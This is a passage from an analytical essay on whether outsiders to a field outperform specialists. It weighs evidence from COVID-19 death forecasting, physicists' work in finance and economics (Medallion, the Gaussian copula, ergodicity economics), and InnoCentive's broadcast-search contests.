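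Levitt's beliefs about immunity depended on biology that a death curve can't establish. According to Times Higher Education, he thought that a population reached herd immunity when just 15 per cent had been infected. In the basic model, that would mean a reproduction number of about 1.2 at the start, far too low to explain how fast the virus had spread. With a reproduction number of 2.5, herd immunity at 15 per cent would require another 45 per cent of people to have already been immune to a new virus. He did suggest that there might be some prior immunity, but an immunologist would have to establish that.

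Levitt complained that when he shared his results, nobody offered to check his numbers and people only told him to stop talking like that. If so, it was a poor response, although checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem. In a later Times Higher Education interview, *‘No regrets’ over Covid scepticism, says Nobelist Michael Levitt*, he regretted the July prediction but argued that many of those counted as COVID-19 deaths would have died anyway. However, the test he had set in July used deaths from all causes, which largely dealt with that objection, and his prediction had failed that test.

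### The Seattle model

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, already worked in public health and is best known for estimating how many people die of each disease around the world. But measuring past deaths and predicting an epidemic are different fields on Ballantyne's definition, because they involve different questions and skills.

IHME's first model also fitted a curve, taking its shape from places the virus had reached earlier, especially Wuhan. For each American state, it estimated the final number of deaths, how fast they would mount up, and when they would start to level off. At the end of March, Nautilus (2020) reported IHME's forecast that daily deaths would peak at 2,271 on 15 April and that the total would reach 81,114 by August. In early April IHME lowered the total to about 60,000, a figure that President Trump cited as a sign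 that the fight would soon be over. The country had about 107,000 deaths by the end of May.

Specialists had objected before the forecast failed. In *Caution Warranted* (2020), Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell wrote that IHME's model had no epidemiological basis. They pointed out that it assumed social distancing would work equally well everywhere, although China had imposed stricter measures than other countries. They also noted that very few places had yet been through a complete wave. The forecasts were unstable too. On 27 March, IHME predicted 10,243 deaths for New York, and three days later it predicted 15,546. Theo Vos, an IHME professor, said in an article that KQED republished that the institute was growing more confident in the shape of the curve. IHME got the date of the peak about right, but it expected deaths to fall much faster than they did. In the simple model above, a lockdown that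 barely gets the reproduction number below one produces a long, slow decline, which may explain the error.

Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, defends the April model. He reads it as a conditional claim about what would happen if every state locked down and stayed locked down, because its web page was headed "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". On that reading, the real death toll can't refute the model, since many states didn't do this. Schroeder, a philosopher and former visiting fellow at IHME, admits that the institute's director, Christopher Murray, called it a forecast.

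The defence works for forecasts of the August total but not for next-day forecasts. People who died on 1 April had mostly caught the virus weeks earlier, so nothing governors did in May could affect that day's deaths. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, checked the ranges that IHME said had a 95 per cent chance of containing the next day's deaths. The actual figure should have fallen outside the range in about 5 per cent of states, but in the first few days they examined, it did so in 51 to 76 per cent. Irregular reporting explains some of these misses, but forecasters are supposed to allow for it. The ranges in IHME's April revisions contained many more of the outcomes, mainly because they were much wider, and its central estimates did not improve.

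In early May IHME rebuilt the model around an SEIR simulation and roughly doubled its forecast of deaths. Murray later said, "We got it wrong the first of April."

### Youyang Gu's model

Gu had degrees in computer science and mathematics from MIT and had written trading algorithms for a living, but he had no training in medicine or epidemiology. According to NDTV's *The 27-Year-Old MIT Grad Who Became A Covid Data Superstar* (2021), he spent a week in April 2020 at his parents' house building a model of COVID-19 deaths.

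He did, however, use the epidemiologists' model. His write-up, *COVID-19 Death Forecasting*, describes an SEIR simulation of each state. He took fixed quantities, such as how long people are infectious, from published studies, most of them based on Wuhan. He used a simple method called grid search to estimate quantities that vary from place to place, such as the death rate and the reproduction number before, during and after a lockdown. With ten possible values for each of two quantities, the program runs all 100 combinations and compares the results with the deaths reported so far. Gu discarded the worst 85 to 95 per cent and combined the rest, giving the most accurate the most weight.

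Searching through so many combinations risks finding one that fits the past only by luck. Gu therefore fitted the model to, for example, the first 20 days of data, tested it on the next 10, and kept only the changes that helped on the days the program hadn't seen. He had brought this skill from finance, where a bad forecast could have got him fired. He also had to learn that states reported tests and hospital admissions inconsistently, which led him to use only deaths. He emailed epidemiologists asking them to check his numbers, and by the end of April the CDC was including his forecasts on its website.

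In late April he predicted 80,000 deaths by 9 May, and the count was 79,926. He also warned of a second wave when states reopened, which his model could represent but IHME's curve couldn't. In October he predicted 231,000 deaths by 1 November, and the count was 230,995. The October result is less impressive than it looks, because around 200,000 of those people had already died when he made the forecast, and errors for individual states tend to cancel out in a national total.

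Daily figures for a single state are a much harsher test. *A Case Study in Model Failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020) compared four models of deaths in New York and found no clear winner. Gu's 95 per cent ranges missed the actual figure 31 per cent of the time, though they improved after April. The test was somewhat unfair to him, because he had designed the ranges for weekly averages and daily reports were erratic. The result still counts against the story that a lone amateur got everything right. One of the paper's co-authors was John Ioannidis, who had also co-written the Santa Clara survey.

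Gu stopped forecasting deaths in October, when dozens of other teams were doing so and a combination of their forecasts was more accurate than his. Murray said in a profile of Gu carried by NDTV that Gu's model would have missed the winter surge because it expected the epidemic to fade. Gu's published assumptions allowed for transmission to rise towards winter, but because he had stopped forecasting, nobody can measure how accurate his model would have been.

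His next project went less well. Marginal Revolution's *Youyang Gu will estimate vaccination numbers and herd immunity* (2020) records that in December 2020 he expected the United States to reach herd immunity by the autumn of 2021. The outcome depended on how many people would accept a vaccine, how long immunity would last and how the virus would change, and past deaths contained little information about any of these. By February he thought it increasingly unlikely that this would happen in 2021. He said so at the top of the project's page and renamed it from "Path to Herd Immunity" to "Path to Normality". In *Lessons from the pandemic's superstar data scientist, Youyang Gu* (Roberts, 2021), he says he gave up modelling altogether that March to "let the other modelers and experts do their work".

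### The Forecast Hub

Stories about three forecasters can't show whether outsiders did better or worse in general. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC ran with a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts, allows a broader comparison. Anyone could submit weekly forecasts in a standard format, and by May 2022 the hub had collected forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

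Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 of these models on weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead, from April 2020 to October 2021. Forecasters gave a set of ranges instead of a single number. The score for each range is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. For a 50 per cent range, the penalty is four times the distance between the outcome and the nearest end of the range. If the range is 40 to 60 and 30 people die, the score is 20 + 4 × 10 = 60. A range of 25 to 75 would have scored 50, so forecasters who are uncertain can score better by giving a wider range.

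The researchers then compared each model with a baseline that predicts deaths will stay at last week's level. The baseline scores 1 by definition. The ensemble takes the middle value of all the teams' forecasts.

| Model | Who ran it | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | The Hub, from all eligible forecasts | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Statisticians and computer scientists | 0.63 | 93% |
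| Karlen-pypm | A particle physicist | 0.64 | 86% |
| OliverWyman-Navigator | A management consultancy | 0.72 | 82% |
| CovidComplete | A software consultant | 0.74 | 80% |
| IHME-SEIR | IHME, after its revision | 0.79 | 59% |
| CU-select | Environmental health scientists at Columbia | 0.92 | 72% |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | Epidemiologists at Johns Hopkins | 0.99 | 82% |
| Baseline | The Hub | 1.00 | 88% |
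| RobertWalraven-ESG | An unaffiliated individual | 1.13 | 51% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | Computer scientists | 1.37 | 31% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 3.17 | 87% |

Of the 25 models other than the ensemble and two naive models, 17 did better than the baseline. Outsiders and specialists appear at both ends of the table, so a forecaster's field was a poor guide to accuracy. Gu's model isn't in the table because only models with at least 47 weeks of forecasts were included. The same NDTV profile quotes Nicholas Reich, who led the Hub, as saying that Gu's model was "consistently among the top".

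In the table, using the epidemiologists' model doesn't quite separate the outsiders who succeeded from those who failed. Quanquan Gu's team at UCLA also put machine learning on top of a compartmental model. He told UCLA it was more accurate than most others, yet over the whole period it did considerably worse than assuming no change. Cramer and colleagues also found that some of the best models were mostly statistical, with little or no mechanism of infection. This makes sense for forecasts of a few weeks, since most of the people who will die in that time have already caught the virus. The mechanism matters more over several months, when behaviour has time to change. Levitt and the early IHME model both failed over that longer period, and Gu's warning about reopening was also about that period.

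Regular scoring made it harder to mistake a run of good forecasts for skill. Google's *An ML-Based Framework for COVID-19 Epidemiology* (2021) reports that over two months its model tied or beat all 33 others on the Hub. Cramer and colleagues found that the leading models changed from one phase of the pandemic to the next, and that every model was the best at predicting at least one week in one place. The ensemble was rarely the best for a single prediction, but it was the only one to beat the baseline in every location. As in the disease-forecasting contest that Sell and colleagues ran, combining forecasts helped more than choosing between types of forecaster.

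Even the ensemble was least accurate when people needed it most. The models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 per cent more error than forecasts one week ahead.

A 2025 study, *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, reviews two earlier studies that compared human and model forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany, Poland and Britain. People tended to predict cases better than the models did, but their combined forecast of deaths was worse than the models' combined forecast. The results were the same when the researchers counted only self-declared experts. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so models can use recent case counts to predict them, whereas new cases depend more on what people are about to do.

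### Experts and the numerate public

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, tested unaided judgment, whereas the teams on the Hub had computers, data and a chance to revise their forecasts every week. In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict the pandemic's effects on the country by the end of the year. They also identified the quarter of the public respondents who scored highest on a numeracy test, which makes the study a rare direct comparison of a general skill with subject knowledge.

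| Median forecast for the UK by 31 December 2020 | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| People infected | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |

Experts and the public both expected far too few deaths. The experts were also overconfident. Each person gave a range they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the number of deaths, but only 36 per cent of the experts' ranges did, compared with 16 per cent for the numerate public and 10 per cent for the public as a whole.

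The experts were volunteers from social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Most were statisticians or mathematical modellers, so many had probably learned about the virus fairly recently. The last two outcomes in the table are also estimates from a team at Imperial College London, and some of the experts may have relied on that team's earlier work.

The numerate public's answers were consistent with one another. They predicted 800,000 infections and 30 deaths per thousand infected people, which implies 24,000 deaths, almost exactly their median forecast. The experts' answers were less consistent, since their figures imply 38,000 deaths and they predicted 30,000. But the numerate public put the number of infections at about an eighth of the later estimate. They may have been reasoning from confirmed cases, which the news reported each evening. Britain was testing few people outside hospitals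 in April 2020, and people who didn't know that could not have realised how many infections the official count was missing.

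## Physicists and mathematicians in finance and economics

Physicists and mathematicians have done extremely well in short-term trading. A trader who buys shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon learns the result the same day, while people who forecast COVID-19 deaths learned within weeks how wrong they were. The trading result also doesn't depend on the trader's qualifications. Physicists and mathematicians have a more mixed record in valuing loans, where it can take years to find out whether a valuation was right. In economic theory, economists often accuse them of announcing things economists already knew.

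### Renaissance Technologies

James Simons, a mathematician and former government code breaker, founded the trading firm Renaissance Technologies and hired very few people from finance. TurtleTrader's *Jim Simons* lists mathematicians, astrophysicists and computational linguists among the staff, and some of the linguists had worked on speech recognition. Recognising speech and predicting prices are plausibly similar problems, since both involve finding faint patterns in long, noisy sequences.

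The firm's Medallion fund, which opened in 1988, may have the best record in the history of investment. Its annual returns averaged 66 per cent before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The finance professor Bradford Cornell, who examined the fund in a 2019 paper, compared it with an imaginary investor who always timed the stock market perfectly (LeCompte, *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise*). That investor's money would have grown by 39.8 per cent a year, while Medallion's compound rate was 63.3 per cent. At Medallion's rate, a dollar becomes about four million dollars in 31 years, though nobody could have earned this in practice because the firm limited the fund's size.

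Luck can't plausibly explain 31 good years in a row. If good and bad years were equally likely, the chance of such a run would be about one in two billion.

Medallion holds thousands of short-term positions, which helps explain how people without a background in finance could do so well. If a rule correctly predicts whether a price will rise or fall 51 per cent of the time, the typical error in its measured success rate after *n* independent trades is 0.5/√*n*. After about 10,000 trades, this error falls to half a percentage point, and the rule's one-point advantage starts to stand out from chance. A firm that makes a thousand such trades a day makes that many in two weeks, while an investor who makes one a month needs more than 800 years. Newcomers who trade as often as the firm can start with bad ideas and discard them quickly, even if they don't know what experienced traders would think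 of them.

Simons refused to give specifics of the method, according to his obituary in Fortune (2024), so outsiders can confirm that the fund made money but not which skill was responsible. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* quotes Gregory Zuckerman, whose book made the returns public, on the firm's other advantages, including cheap borrowing, better data and a willingness to keep the fund small. A doctorate in mathematics provides none of these. Cornell also found the returns of two funds that the firm runs for outside investors "relatively mundane and in no way comparable to Medallion", as Institutional Investor's *The Famed Medallion Fund Is Crushing It* reports, so the firm's talent evidently wasn't enough to produce such returns in all its funds.

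Medallion is much weaker evidence about physicists in general. If a hundred groups of physicists had started funds and ninety-nine had closed, people would still write about the one that made a fortune. A fair test would include the failures. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) concludes that the fund "stands alone" and offers investors few lessons, if any.

*Response to "Worrying Trends in Econophysics"*, by the University of Houston physicist McCauley, offers broader evidence. McCauley says that banks and trading houses have hired physicists since the 1980s and take few economists, because economists don't know enough mathematics. His main example is the energy company Enron, where he gave a talk in June 2000 to thirty modellers, nearly all of them from physics and engineering and none from economics. The example is awkward because Enron went bankrupt the following year.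 McCauley blames the managers, and he may be right. He says they made the modellers price options on gas stored in the ground, which so few people traded that the modellers had to "invent statistics out of thin air".

### The Gaussian copula

The people who valued bundles of loans had a similar shortage of data. In the late 1990s banks began to sell large numbers of securities called collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. To make a CDO, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on their income in layers called tranches. If borrowers default, the owners of the lowest tranche lose money first, and the owners of the top tranche lose money only if a great many borrowers default. The value of each tranche therefore depends on how likely the borrowers are to default together.

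MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace the standard way of estimating this to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who developed it between 1987 and 1991. It later became known as the Gaussian copula. In its simplest form, the modeller gives every borrower a score drawn from a bell curve, and a borrower defaults if the score is too low. If each borrower has a 2 per cent chance of default, the cut-off is 2.05 standard deviations below the average. The modeller then links the scores by building each of them from two parts, which also follow bell curves:

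score = √ρ × (state of the economy) + √(1 − ρ) × (the borrower's own luck).

Here ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. A computer draws random values for the state of the economy and each borrower's luck many thousands of times and counts the defaults each time, which gives the probability of each level of loss.

The average loss is 2 per cent of the loans whatever the correlation ρ, but the risk to the top tranche rises steeply as ρ increases. By Vasicek's formula for a very large pool, the chance that more than a fifth of the borrowers default is about 1 in 28,000 when ρ is 0.1, 1 in 150 when it is 0.3, and 1 in 40 when it is 0.6.

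Vasicek's model covered whether borrowers would default within a fixed period, and David X. Li extended the approach to when they would default. Li had trained in actuarial science and statistics, and he borrowed a technique from research on annuities for married couples, treating a company's default as a death. When a husband or wife dies, the survivor's risk of dying goes up. Actuaries found that allowing for this "broken heart" effect reduced the value of a joint annuity by about 5 per cent. They used a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions (here, for each spouse's age at death) into a joint one.

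The mathematics used for the deaths of couples could be applied to the defaults of companies because the two problems have the same form, but there was far less evidence to support its use. Insurers can observe the deaths of a great many couples, whereas there were hardly any data on how companies default together. Estimating the correlation for mortgage-backed securities was even harder.

Modellers at investment banks filled this gap by assuming that every pair of companies in a pool had the same correlation, then working out which value would reproduce the market prices of tranches. Rating agencies, which grade securities for safety, relied largely on judgment. As MacKenzie and Spears report in a companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), Standard & Poor's introduced a system in 2001 that set the correlation at 0.3 both for two securities backed by subprime mortgages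 and for two companies in the same industry.

The 0.3 correlation replaced everything a housing specialist might have known. Mortgage borrowers in different cities can all get into trouble at once if house prices fall across the country. Records of subprime securities went back only to the 1990s, a period of almost continuously rising house prices, so they contained little sign of this danger. The traditional buyers of the riskier mortgage securities had studied the underlying loans carefully, but demand from CDOs displaced them. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had no model of its own.

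MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight modellers before the financial crisis of 2008 began, and the five who gave an opinion of Li's formula all knew its weaknesses. Four disliked it, including three who had helped to develop it. One of them, asked what was unsatisfactory about it, joked that the interviewers might run out of tape. The fifth, a junior modeller, came closest to defending it but admitted that it underestimated extreme events. Five people are a small sample, but they spoke before the crash, so they weren't making excuses for it. Their answers contrast with the popular story, in which the formula caused the crisis, and with Salmon (2009), who wrote in *Recipe for Disaster* that its users largely ignored warnings about its limitations because it was making them so much money.

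They kept using the model because their employers' accounting depended on it. A trader who sold a ten-year contract wanted the whole expected profit to count towards that year's bonus. Auditors would allow this only if they trusted the valuation, and they trusted the model that everybody else used. A modeller with a better model could have lost money for years, because other traders would still be setting prices with the old one.

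On most days, modellers could adjust the Gaussian copula to match the market prices of CDOs exactly. On some days in 2005, and much more often after the crisis began in 2007, no correlation would reproduce the prices. Even when the model did match them, the prices came from traders who were using the same model. A match therefore showed only that the traders agreed with each other, whereas Medallion's profits showed whether its predictions had come true. The copula's predictions could be tested only later, when borrowers repaid or defaulted.

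The model's users at banks lost around a billion dollars, which a large bank can survive. The losses that crippled institutions came from mortgage CDOs: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS. The rating agencies had mostly graded these with simpler models related to Li's. Some CDO builders ran programs to find the highest-yielding (and therefore riskiest) pools that would still earn top ratings. MacKenzie and Spears call Salmon "quite wrong" to focus on Li, and their evidence supports them. Better mathematics wouldn't have let the agencies predict house prices, and few of their customers had any reason to ask about them.

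### The quarrel over econophysics

Some physicists try to explain the economy, and they call their subject econophysics. In 2006 four sympathetic economists, Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod, criticized it in "Worrying trends in econophysics". They said that econophysicists didn't know what economists had already done, which one of the four compared to writing a paper on quantum physics that mentions no earlier work. They also said that econophysicists resisted rigorous statistics and expected to find universal laws where there might be none. Finally, they objected to models in which people exchange a fixed total of money, as particles exchange energy. The total in a real economy changes because banks create money whenever they lend.

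McCauley conceded much of this. He called conservation of money "a silly assumption" and agreed that physicists had no good reason to expect universal laws in markets. But he rejected the advice to learn from economists. He thought the data had refuted the standard theory of supply and demand, so physicists should build their models from market data and read economics mainly to avoid repeating its mistakes.

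This is the first of the three defences that Ballantyne describes, that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. It requires a lot of evidence, because economics contains much more than one theory of equilibrium. A physicist who thinks that theory is worthless could still learn from economists how lending works. McCauley evidently thinks it matters whether people know earlier work, at least when a physicist wrote it, because he also complains that econophysicists neglect M. F. M. Osborne, whom he calls the first econophysicist and who published an influential model of share prices in 1958.

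Ormerod (2016), in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"*, credits econophysics with important additions to knowledge. He also reports that econophysicists' ignorance of economics and weak statistics were still obstacles, and that economists and policymakers paid the field little attention.

Physicists can do better than this when they work alongside specialists, as Robert May did when he turned to epidemics. Fischer Black, who trained as a physicist, developed the standard theory of option prices with Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, using the mathematics of particles jostled in a liquid.

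### Ole Peters and the coin

Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, argues in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019) that the prevailing theory of decisions under uncertainty rests on a mistake about averages. This is a far more ambitious claim than most econophysicists make.

His best-known example is a game with a fair coin. Heads multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails. One of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

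In a game where each round is equally likely to raise a player's money by 50 per cent or cut it by 40 per cent, someone who starts with $100 is equally likely to have $225, $90, $90 or $36 after two rounds. The average is $110.25, although three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, but the median player has 52 cents and about 86 per cent of players have lost money. The average is high because a few players win enormous sums. A milder version of the same effect explains why Medallion's returns averaged 66 per cent a year but compounded at only 63.3 per cent.

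Physicists call a quantity ergodic if its average over many parallel cases equals its average over time in a single case. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic. Peters accuses economists of assuming ergodicity indiscriminately and recommends choosing whatever makes wealth grow fastest over time.

The arithmetic is right, but economists have not advised people to maximise their average wealth for a very long time. In expected-utility theory, a person considers how much each outcome would be worth to them and weights it by its probability. An extra dollar is usually worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. A common way to represent this is to measure utility by the logarithm of wealth. Each round of the game then changes expected utility by

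½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = −0.053,

so the person refuses to play, as the economist Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, points out. The result is simply the logarithm of Peters's 0.949.

The growth rule also determines how much to bet. If the player stakes only a fraction *f* of their wealth each round, one head and one tail together multiply that wealth by (1 + 0.5*f*)(1 − 0.4*f*). This is largest when *f* is a quarter, and wealth then grows by about 0.6 per cent a round. John Kelly published this principle in 1956.

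Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows that for dividing money between shares and a safe investment, Peters's rule is a special case of one that Merton published in 1969:

share of wealth in the risky asset = (expected return − safe return) ÷ (γ × variance of the risky return).

The number γ measures how much a person dislikes risk, and Peters's growth rule sets it at 1 for everybody. Suppose shares return 5 percentage points more than the safe investment, with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. Under Peters's rule, everyone should put 0.05 ÷ 0.2², or 125 per cent, of their wealth into shares, borrowing the extra 25 per cent. A cautious person with a γ of 3 would put in 42 per cent under Merton's formula.

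Peters credits Kelly's work and describes his own contribution as the modest one of framing the matter as a question of ergodicity. The more damaging objection is that he misdescribes what economists believe. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected-utility theory can deal with a one-time choice, so it needs no assumption about averages over time, whereas Peters's own theory does.

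They also give an example in which the fastest growth rate is plainly a bad guide. A person with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies their wealth by ten every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance each round that it shrinks by a factor of 10^200,000. Almost anyone would choose B, which has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of producing $10 million. But the growth rule averages the power of ten by which wealth changes each round. A scores −3 and B scores about −19 (0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000), so the rule favours A.

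Peters could reply that his rule is meant for the long run, in which almost everyone who stuck with B would be ruined. But people often have to make decisions that affect them for only a few rounds. The example also counts against logarithmic utility, which gives the same answer as his rule, but economists can choose another utility function.

Outsiders can easily mistake an old result for a new one, because most of the usual checks won't reveal the error. A physicist who reviews the calculations will find them correct. Only someone who knows the other field can say that the result is old, or that nobody there holds the view under attack. By Toda's count, just three of Peters's 22 published papers had appeared in journals remotely related to economics. Repeating old work can be harmless. Luis Alvarez's iridium test also turned out to be an old idea, but geologists still learned something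 new from the measurement. Rediscovery does more harm when the claim to novelty is also the evidence that an entire profession is wrong.

Peters and his colleagues say that their critics have misunderstood them. Matthew Ford and the economist John Kay argued that ergodicity economics avoids the real problem, because it applies only where no measurable uncertainty remains. The response, *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, accepts that this criticism would be fair if Ford and Kay had described the theory correctly, but says they did not. Other researchers have taken up the approach, and *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) applies it to game theory.

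Peters has better support from experiments. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder, Rabe and colleagues had people choose between gambles in two settings. In one, wins and losses were fixed sums of money, and in the other they multiplied the player's wealth. The participants were more cautious when the outcomes multiplied their wealth, roughly as the growth rule predicts. This is evidence against the view that each person has a single fixed utility function, which should describe their choices in both settings.

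The experiment had only 18 participants, and Doctor and colleagues had already criticised its design. Only ten of the 312 choices each person made in a setting counted towards the payment, but the analysis treated every choice as if it were the only one. Outcomes that multiply are also harder to judge, and people tend to avoid gambles they can't assess.

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026) reports a new experiment in which every choice changed the participant's wealth, with an analysis registered in advance. The results strongly supported the growth rule's numerical predictions. Peters co-wrote the paper, so an independent replication would help, but Toda's complaint that the theory makes few testable predictions now looks much weaker.

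The new result is evidence about how people behave, and economists could accept it without agreeing that expected utility theory rests on a mistake about averages. They have known for decades that people often depart from the theory, and have given Nobel prizes for showing how. Doctor and colleagues, who reject nearly everything else in Peters's article, think that the two theories should "collaborate" in explaining experiments of this kind, because the participants face both uncertainty and change over time.

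## Outsiders who win scientific problem-solving contests

Newcomers to a field often can't tell whether their answer to one of its problems is new or useful. In a scientific contest they don't have to, because whoever has the problem judges the answers. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way of finding a ship's longitude. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem by inventing a clock that kept good time at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the board of judges, had thought that only astronomy could provide a solution.

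*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) examines *broadcast search*, in which an organisation publishes a problem, lets anyone answer, and pays only for an answer that works. The paper studies a modern version run by InnoCentive, a company that grew out of the drug maker Eli Lilly. Firms brought InnoCentive problems, most of which their own laboratories had tried and failed to solve, sometimes for years. Its staff helped each firm write a two- or three-page statement of the problem, with a deadline, a prize (typically $25,000) and the criteria for a solution. InnoCentive then sent the problem to its members, who eventually numbered more than 80,000. The firm's scientists judged the answers without knowing who had written them.

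Between 2001 and 2005, 26 firms posted 166 problems. On average, about 240 people read each full statement and ten sent in an answer. The firms accepted solutions to 49 of the problems, just under 30 per cent. That is impressive for problems that had defeated well-funded laboratories, but it doesn't show that outsiders are better than insiders, because nobody offered the same problems and prizes to a fresh group of specialists. Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2007) say in *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* that they had no basis for comparing the result with ordinary laboratory work.

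### How far away the winners were

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted answers. Of the 320 who gave complete replies, 39 had won. Each person rated how far the problem was from their own field on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant inside it, 4 at its boundary and 7 outside it. The researchers then estimated the effect of this distance on winning, after allowing for other differences such as the hours each person had worked.

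They report that each step away from a person's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 per cent. For someone with a 12 per cent chance of winning, about average in the survey, moving all six steps across the scale would raise that chance to a little over 14 per cent. Their statistical method normally gives changes in probability, so they may have meant 3.3 percentage points per step, a much larger effect.

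The same paper reports a simpler figure that avoids this ambiguity, a correlation of 0.088 between distance and winning. This implies that winners rated the distance at about 3.3 on average and losers at about 2.8. So the typical winner rated the problem as slightly further from their expertise than the typical loser did, but still within their own field.

The evidence for even this small difference is weak. The 3.3 per cent figure just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If distance made no difference, chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in twenty. When the researchers left out the 36 people who had worked in teams, the estimate shrank slightly and that probability rose to about one in nine.

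Retellings have exaggerated the finding. The New York Academy of Sciences' *How an Innovation Challenge Advances Scientific Research* says that winners are most likely to come from a field "six disciplines removed from the problem". The survey didn't count disciplines, so someone may have misread its six-step scale.

Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, tested the idea again on InnoCentive with the same scale and 230 later submissions. Distance by itself made no visible difference. It multiplied the odds of winning by an estimated 0.99, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.29, so a modest benefit or handicap is possible. The time people spent on their answers mattered much more. Among those who worked long hours, outsiders did best when they concentrated on a few areas of knowledge, and insiders when they drew on many. This pattern makes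 sense, but it comes from splitting a small sample by three factors at once, so it needs confirmation.

### Specialists from somewhere else

One of InnoCentive's problems came from a laboratory that had noticed signs of disease in a drug study and couldn't work out what they meant for the drug's safety. The firm had consulted leading toxicologists inside and outside the company, without success. After it broadcast the problem, a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography, the use of crystals to study protein structure, solved it within weeks. She used methods common in her field, but she would not normally have come across a toxicology problem.

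In another case, four people won prizes for different ways of delivering a food-grade polymer. They were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, an industrial scientist and a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin. Each used an approach familiar in their own line of work but new to the firm.

The outsiders who won were specialists, as were most other entrants. About 65 per cent of those surveyed had doctorates. When members joined InnoCentive, they chose their scientific interests from a list of up to 60, and in Jeppesen and Lakhani's full analysis, those who chose fewer did slightly better. Lakhani and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they compared problems instead of people. A firm was more likely to get a solution if each entrant had only a few interests but the group's interests covered a wide range.

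Nearly three-quarters of the winners said that their answer built partly or wholly on earlier solutions, either their own or other people's. The losers did this about as often, so it doesn't explain who won. But it does show that people brought methods into the new field that had already worked for them or their colleagues.

This is a narrower kind of transfer than a general talent for solving problems. A contest also avoids relying on one person to notice that a familiar method applies, which most of the students who read about the fortress before trying the tumour puzzle failed to do. A toxicologist can't search for a useful idea in crystallography without knowing that it exists, but if hundreds of specialists read the problem, only one of them has to recognise that a method they know would help.

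The firm supplied much of the local knowledge. Its scientists chose a question worth answering, described the constraints and set the standard for success. They could also test the crystallographer's answer, so they did not need to trust her judgment on toxicology in general.

### The best of many and the typical one

These winners were selected in several ways that make them unrepresentative of outsiders in general. First, the firms mostly posted problems on which the usual methods had already failed, which removed much of the insiders' advantage. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that the judges may have favoured answers that looked different from their own failed attempts.

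The solvers then chose for themselves whether to enter. Of the 14,659 people who opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted an answer and 59 won. An insider might enter with a fairly ordinary idea, while someone from a distant field might enter only after recognising a problem that their own methods could solve. In that case, distant entrants would do well even if distance were a handicap for most people. The researchers used a statistical correction for people's decisions to enter, but they knew how far a person's field was from the problem only for those who submitted an answer, so they couldn't correct for this possibility directly.

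In Jeppesen and Lakhani's data, women made up 15.6 per cent of the people who opened a problem, 11.4 per cent of those who submitted an answer, and 15 per cent of the winners. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that exclusion from the scientific establishment may give women a fresh approach. They also suggest that women may enter only when they are very confident of winning, which would explain why they were less likely than men to submit an answer but more likely to win when they did.

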